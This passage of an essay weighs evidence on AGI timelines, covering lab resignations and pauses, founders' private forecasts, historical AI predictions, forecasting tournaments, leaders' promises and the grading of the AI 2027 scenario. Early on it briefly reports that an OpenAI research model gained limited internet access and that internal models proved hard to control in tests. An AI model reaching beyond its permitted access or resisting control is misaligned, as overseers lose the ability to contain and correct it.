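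Quitting a job like that is stronger evidence of sincerity than giving an interview, although outsiders don't know how much money either man lost. But both objected to how their companies handled risk, which isn't the same as expecting AGI by a particular year. Staying doesn't show disbelief either. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. He and Coxon both took the danger seriously but reached different conclusions about where to work.

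OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's leaders said the September pause lost the company ground to its competitors. If so, they were willing to give up some of their competitive position for safety, which suggests that they thought the model was dangerous enough to justify the loss.

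The pause is much weaker evidence about timelines. A company that expects AGI soon has more reason to fear its models but also more reason to fear losing the race, so that expectation could make it more or less willing to pause. The pause was also short, at eleven days. OpenAI was facing lawsuits and growing public concern at the time, so it might have paused to protect its reputation even if its leaders expected AGI in 2040.

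On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had proved hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

This suggests that talk of rapid progress is not only for investors. A company can't sell a model it can't release, so in that respect these fears make poor advertising. But the report appeared five days after Anthropic's listing, and news of a secret, extremely powerful model might excite shareholders. "Many employees" could be a small share of two large workforces, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. A model can also be too dangerous to release, for example because it is very good at hacking, and still be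 unable to do most jobs.

### What the founders wrote in private

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission, and the case made many of the founders' messages public. The founders wrote these messages long before ChatGPT, with no public audience in mind. They are better evidence of what the founders believed at the time than testimony in the case, which witnesses gave years later, when the outcome of a lawsuit was at stake.

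In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, sent Musk a forecast. He expected that within three years AI would solve robotics, prove a long-standing theorem and start winning programming competitions consistently. He thought that in as little as four years, computers would be powerful enough that an overnight experiment might produce AGI, if researchers had the right algorithm. He expected them to find it after another two to four years of experiments, between 2023 and 2025.

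So at least one founder gave short timelines in private as well as in public. But the message was also partly a sales pitch, since Musk was then a major funder of OpenAI and Sutskever was explaining why it needed much more computing power.

A message from September 2017 is better evidence, because sending it put that funding at risk. Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that his proposed terms could give him absolute control over AGI. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a non-profit. They probably wouldn't have started this quarrel over a technology they didn't expect to exist, though they also wanted power for themselves. In a private journal from that period, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. Brockman could both want the money and believe in AGI, and neither the quarrel nor the journal entry shows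 when he expected it.

Sutskever's forecast is old enough to check. AI has since proved long-standing theorems and won programming competitions, but several years later than he predicted. Robotics is still not solved, and 2025 ended without AGI by most definitions. He was right about the direction when few people agreed with him, and he built his career on that belief, but his dates were too early. Strong evidence that someone believes a forecast therefore doesn't show that it is accurate.

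## How short and long forecasts have scored

Sutskever's dates were too early, like those of many AI pioneers before him, and these failures gave short timelines a bad reputation. Since 2022, however, most forecasters have expected too little of AI.

### The failures that made early dates suspect

In 1955 four scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in a document that gave artificial intelligence its name. Ten men would spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The organisers promised "a significant advance" on "one or more" of these problems, though people often remember the proposal as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer. Even the more modest promise was far too optimistic. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons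 of famous AI predictions*, judged that almost sixty years later nobody had fully accomplished any of the tasks.

The proposal would have looked trustworthy at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed one of IBM's first computers, helped write it. Machines could already do calculations that had required skilled people, and nobody yet knew that understanding a sentence would be much harder for them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, made a better forecast in 1965 when he predicted that the field's early successes would lead to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone choosing between the two forecasts by credentials would have picked the wrong one.

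Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, made bolder claims. In a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, he said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind within a "visible future" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020). The two men also expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years (University at Buffalo, *Philosophy of Computer Science*), but it took forty.

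Simon's most famous prediction was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. AGIRecord, a site that collects old AGI predictions, traces it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Another site's *This week in The History of AI* credits *The New Science of Management Decision*, published in 1960. The deadline was therefore either 1980 or 1985, and he was badly wrong either way.

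In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed.

These failures are also weaker evidence against short timelines than they seem, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts of early dates can be shown to be wrong. If AGI arrives in 2032, Simon's forecast of 1985 will have been 47 years too early and a 1965 forecast of 2100 will have been 68 years too late, but nobody could have shown the second error before 2032. A fair comparison of short and long forecasts needs questions that can be settled before AGI exists.

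### The 2022 tournament, three years later

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked many such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests, and neither superforecasters nor experts had thought any of the four actual results likely.

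| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would mean that the experts gave the whole set about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But better language models helped with all four, so the experts' real advantage is much smaller.

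The experts may also have done well on AI partly because they were optimistic about technology in general. In the same tournament, experts on climate technology did worse than superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' forecast was 32 times.

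Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even their combined median didn't clearly beat it. This somewhat supports forecasters who extrapolate METR's chart, at least over a few years.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. The most accurate forecasters did not lean towards either side of the argument about AI. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust.

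### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd scored newer forecasts in October 2026, including those he had made himself as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
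| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, so the typical forecasts were even further off. He did not expect AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. AI reached the time horizon in the typical forecast eight months early.

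He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. On a very hard test, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that seems to be failing may be improving quickly. His later forecasts were more accurate, although the one for AI companies' revenue may have been too high.

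A group with much shorter timelines did better on some of the same measures. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast that year's progress. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI reports that the group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's forecast, made in August 2025, was lower even though it was for a date a year later.

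AI Digest's forecasters were also nearly right about AI's score on a test of machine-learning research. They underestimated its score on cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual) and overestimated its score on fixing real software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

Their worst underestimate was of revenue. Although they were among the most optimistic people about AI's near future, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even from the correct starting figure, the growth they expected would have produced only about $22 billion.

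In this group, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. As in the tournament, one-year accuracy did not distinguish good long-run forecasts from bad ones.

Some people who follow the field closely have also underestimated its progress. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

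### Mathematics ahead of the forecasts

The largest recorded error concerns mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, it came about 28 years earlier than the median forecast and less than two years after the survey.

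By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a result like the Navier–Stokes solution by December 2027. He had assumed that AI might get good at problems with known answers long before it could find new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had been one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

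Researchers also got the order of events wrong. As a group, respondents to the same survey expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every human task, in 2042, about twelve years before they expected AI to solve a Millennium problem. AI appears to have solved one while still unable to do many ordinary jobs.

Armstrong and colleagues had given a reason for caution about dates like these. People can solve some problems at a fairly predictable rate through hard work, but others, such as the Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium Prize problems, need an insight that could come at any time. If AGI also depends on a missing insight, forecasters could be wrong by decades in either direction.

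### What company leaders promised

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests a rule of thumb that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger, a small tracker that uses AI models to check its verdicts, gives harsher scores in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, including one each from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

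Musk's forecast is the clearest failure. He predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, but at that point the best model on METR's chart had only an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person about five hours. He also predicted AGI in 2026, a deadline that passes at the end of December.

Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The prediction is hard to disprove because he said only that this might happen, and how well it held up depends on the kind of work. General assistants that book trips or order food found few regular users in 2025, but programmers took up coding agents quickly. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year.

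In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code. He was far off for the software industry as a whole, where estimates in early 2026 ranged from 25% to 40%, according to HNGN's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could make software engineers obsolete within 12 months* (2026). The record at his own company is more complicated.

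| Date | Source | AI's share of Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90%, which he then limited to "many teams" |
| October 2025 | Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher | About 50% of merged code |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | "Pretty much 100%" |
| February 2026 | Mike Krieger, chief product officer | "Effectively 100%" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's published figure | More than 80% of merged code |

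Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the organisation's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he counted only code that engineers had merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. Including scripts run once and thrown away would have brought the count closer to 90%. He was less worried by the missed deadline than by Amodei's claim that the prediction had come true.

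Fortune (2026) reported Cherny's figure, and The Indian Express' *‘Claude writing Claude’* reported Krieger's. Both were higher than the one Anthropic published months later in *When AI builds itself*. The executives may have been counting different things, but the most carefully defined figure is also the lowest, which is a good reason to give informal statements less weight.

On Todd's rule, AI should have reached 90% between September 2025 and September 2026. The figure of "more than 80%" in May 2026 roughly fits that rule. On the blog Daring Fireball, *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei had been too glib but not entirely wrong, though the blogger had saved his prediction a year earlier hoping to laugh at it.

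A delay of up to a year makes the whole wait up to three times as long as promised. In January 2025 Amodei said AI would be better than people at almost everything in two to three years. If the same factor applied, such AI would arrive between January 2027 and January 2034. But Todd derived the rule from promises about the next few months, after seeing how they turned out, and nobody knows whether it works for longer forecasts.

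The verdict on the tracker's other miss depends heavily on the test. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marked this as wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his career advice, but it doesn't measure whether AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans. People could have the same argument over an AGI forecast if machines can do most jobs but people still hold them.

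### Anthropic's date of early 2027

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is the most important forecast nearly due. In November 2025, Greenblatt set out how to score it in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, noting that the company had worded the forecast in two ways. In a blog post, Anthropic said it expected these systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In its formal submission to the White House, it said only that they "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027, though it also said they would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

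Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50% and put his own at 6%. He would count the forecast as wrong if, by July 2027, AI clearly could not run AI research without human help, or do most remote scientific and office work. He then worked backwards to find what would have to happen first.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering work that AI can usually complete alone |
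|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Far beyond that | Nearly all research engineering |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI exists |

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic met the middle milestones. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI quadrupled their output, which would put the company ahead of schedule. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller, and Kokotajlo's estimate for programmers in August was only a doubling. The December milestone looks out of reach on public evidence, including what Anthropic told investors this autumn.

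But Greenblatt's forecasts were also too slow. He had expected METR's time horizons to reach about 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached both in the spring. In April he admitted in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had particularly misjudged large programming projects whose results AI can easily check. He had expected AI to handle projects of this kind about four times as long as the METR tasks it could handle, but the factor was around 20. An AI that can test its work keeps finding and correcting its mistakes, so the length of the project matters much less. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

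Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark is twice as confident about a similar event. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May he put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. This suggests that he doubted the company's earlier date of early 2027 for powerful AI. If powerful AI can run AI research alone, he saw up to a 40% chance of not having it even by the end of 2028. Amodei, however, repeated in January 2026 that AI could match Nobel Prize winners at research in 2026 or 2027.

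If the date passes without powerful AI, this will be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgement. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a 50% forecast and Greenblatt's 6% are equally likely to be right. The chance of a miss is 50% under the first and 94% under the second, so after a miss the reader should be about 65% confident in Greenblatt's view. If powerful AI arrives on time, the reader should be 89% confident in Anthropic's.

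### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) reported that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace.

AI 2027, published in April 2025, predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months instead of two, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the predicted speed. But its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 also predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%.

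The overall figure depends on how one combines the results. The group averaged its predictions by category to get 65%. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, which the group considered less important. Because of an error, the chart published with the scenario did not match the model behind it, so METR's 80% time horizon grew either at the predicted pace or at two-thirds of it, depending on which of the two is used.

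By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Progress had sped up, but the group had also dropped its oldest predictions from the calculation, including those for test scores in mid-2025. The missed software score was among them, so part of the rise may come from the change in method.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast was a year later than the scenario, so even he expected events to run somewhat behind it. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed in July 2027 would happen around April 2028. So far, the record fits his median better than the year in the scenario's title.

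The group did worse on politics and public opinion. It had expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened. It had also expected one American company to lead its rivals by three to nine months, but judged the gap at the end of 2025 to be two months at most. Its biggest error was to expect the public to care much more about AI. AI Digest's forecasters made the same mistake. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

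These grades cover the scenario's early period, when progress is slow. It is too early to grade its central claim, that AI will take over AI research and improve explosively.

### What the scores imply about AGI dates

On the AI questions settled so far, forecasters usually expected less progress than occurred. This is strong evidence that, by 2025, influential optimists had not led forecasters in general to expect too much, at least over the following year or two. Company leaders did promise too much, as the incentive explanation predicts, but the superforecasters who seemed most resistant to their enthusiasm underestimated progress by more than the leaders overestimated it.

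The result depends on which forecasts are scored. Todd mostly scored measurable quantities with a clear trend, and found that people were too cautious. AI Forecast Ledger picks the most prominent public claims, and only one of its five settled predictions came true. That prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. State of AI Report is less selective, because it grades every prediction it has published. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. But it attached no probabilities to them, so nobody can compare the 33 with an expected number.

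Todd also has a stake in his conclusion. In March 2025 he published an argument that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. His finding that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow supports that argument, although he says his own were too slow as well. The result also depends on the period he chose, since someone who scored forecasts of software engineering tests in the summer of 2025 would have found that the optimists expected progress too early.

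Todd reports that he and most other forecasters have also been right to expect no large effects on GDP and employment so far. Observer points to recent American graduates, whose unemployment rate was 5.7% at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% for the whole workforce. AI may explain part of that difference, but the comparison alone can't show how much. Small effects so far don't settle the argument over timelines, because many people with short timelines expected them too.

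A forecaster can expect AI to pass tests later than it does and still expect AGI too early. Suppose that in 2024 she expected AI to master hard mathematics in 2030 and to become AGI four years later, but AI masters it in 2026. If she still thinks the last stage will take four years, she should now expect AGI in 2030. She could instead conclude that mathematics was easier for AI than she had realised, and that the skills it still lacks will take ten years. She would then expect AGI in 2036, two years later than before, even though AI mastered mathematics four years earlier than she predicted.
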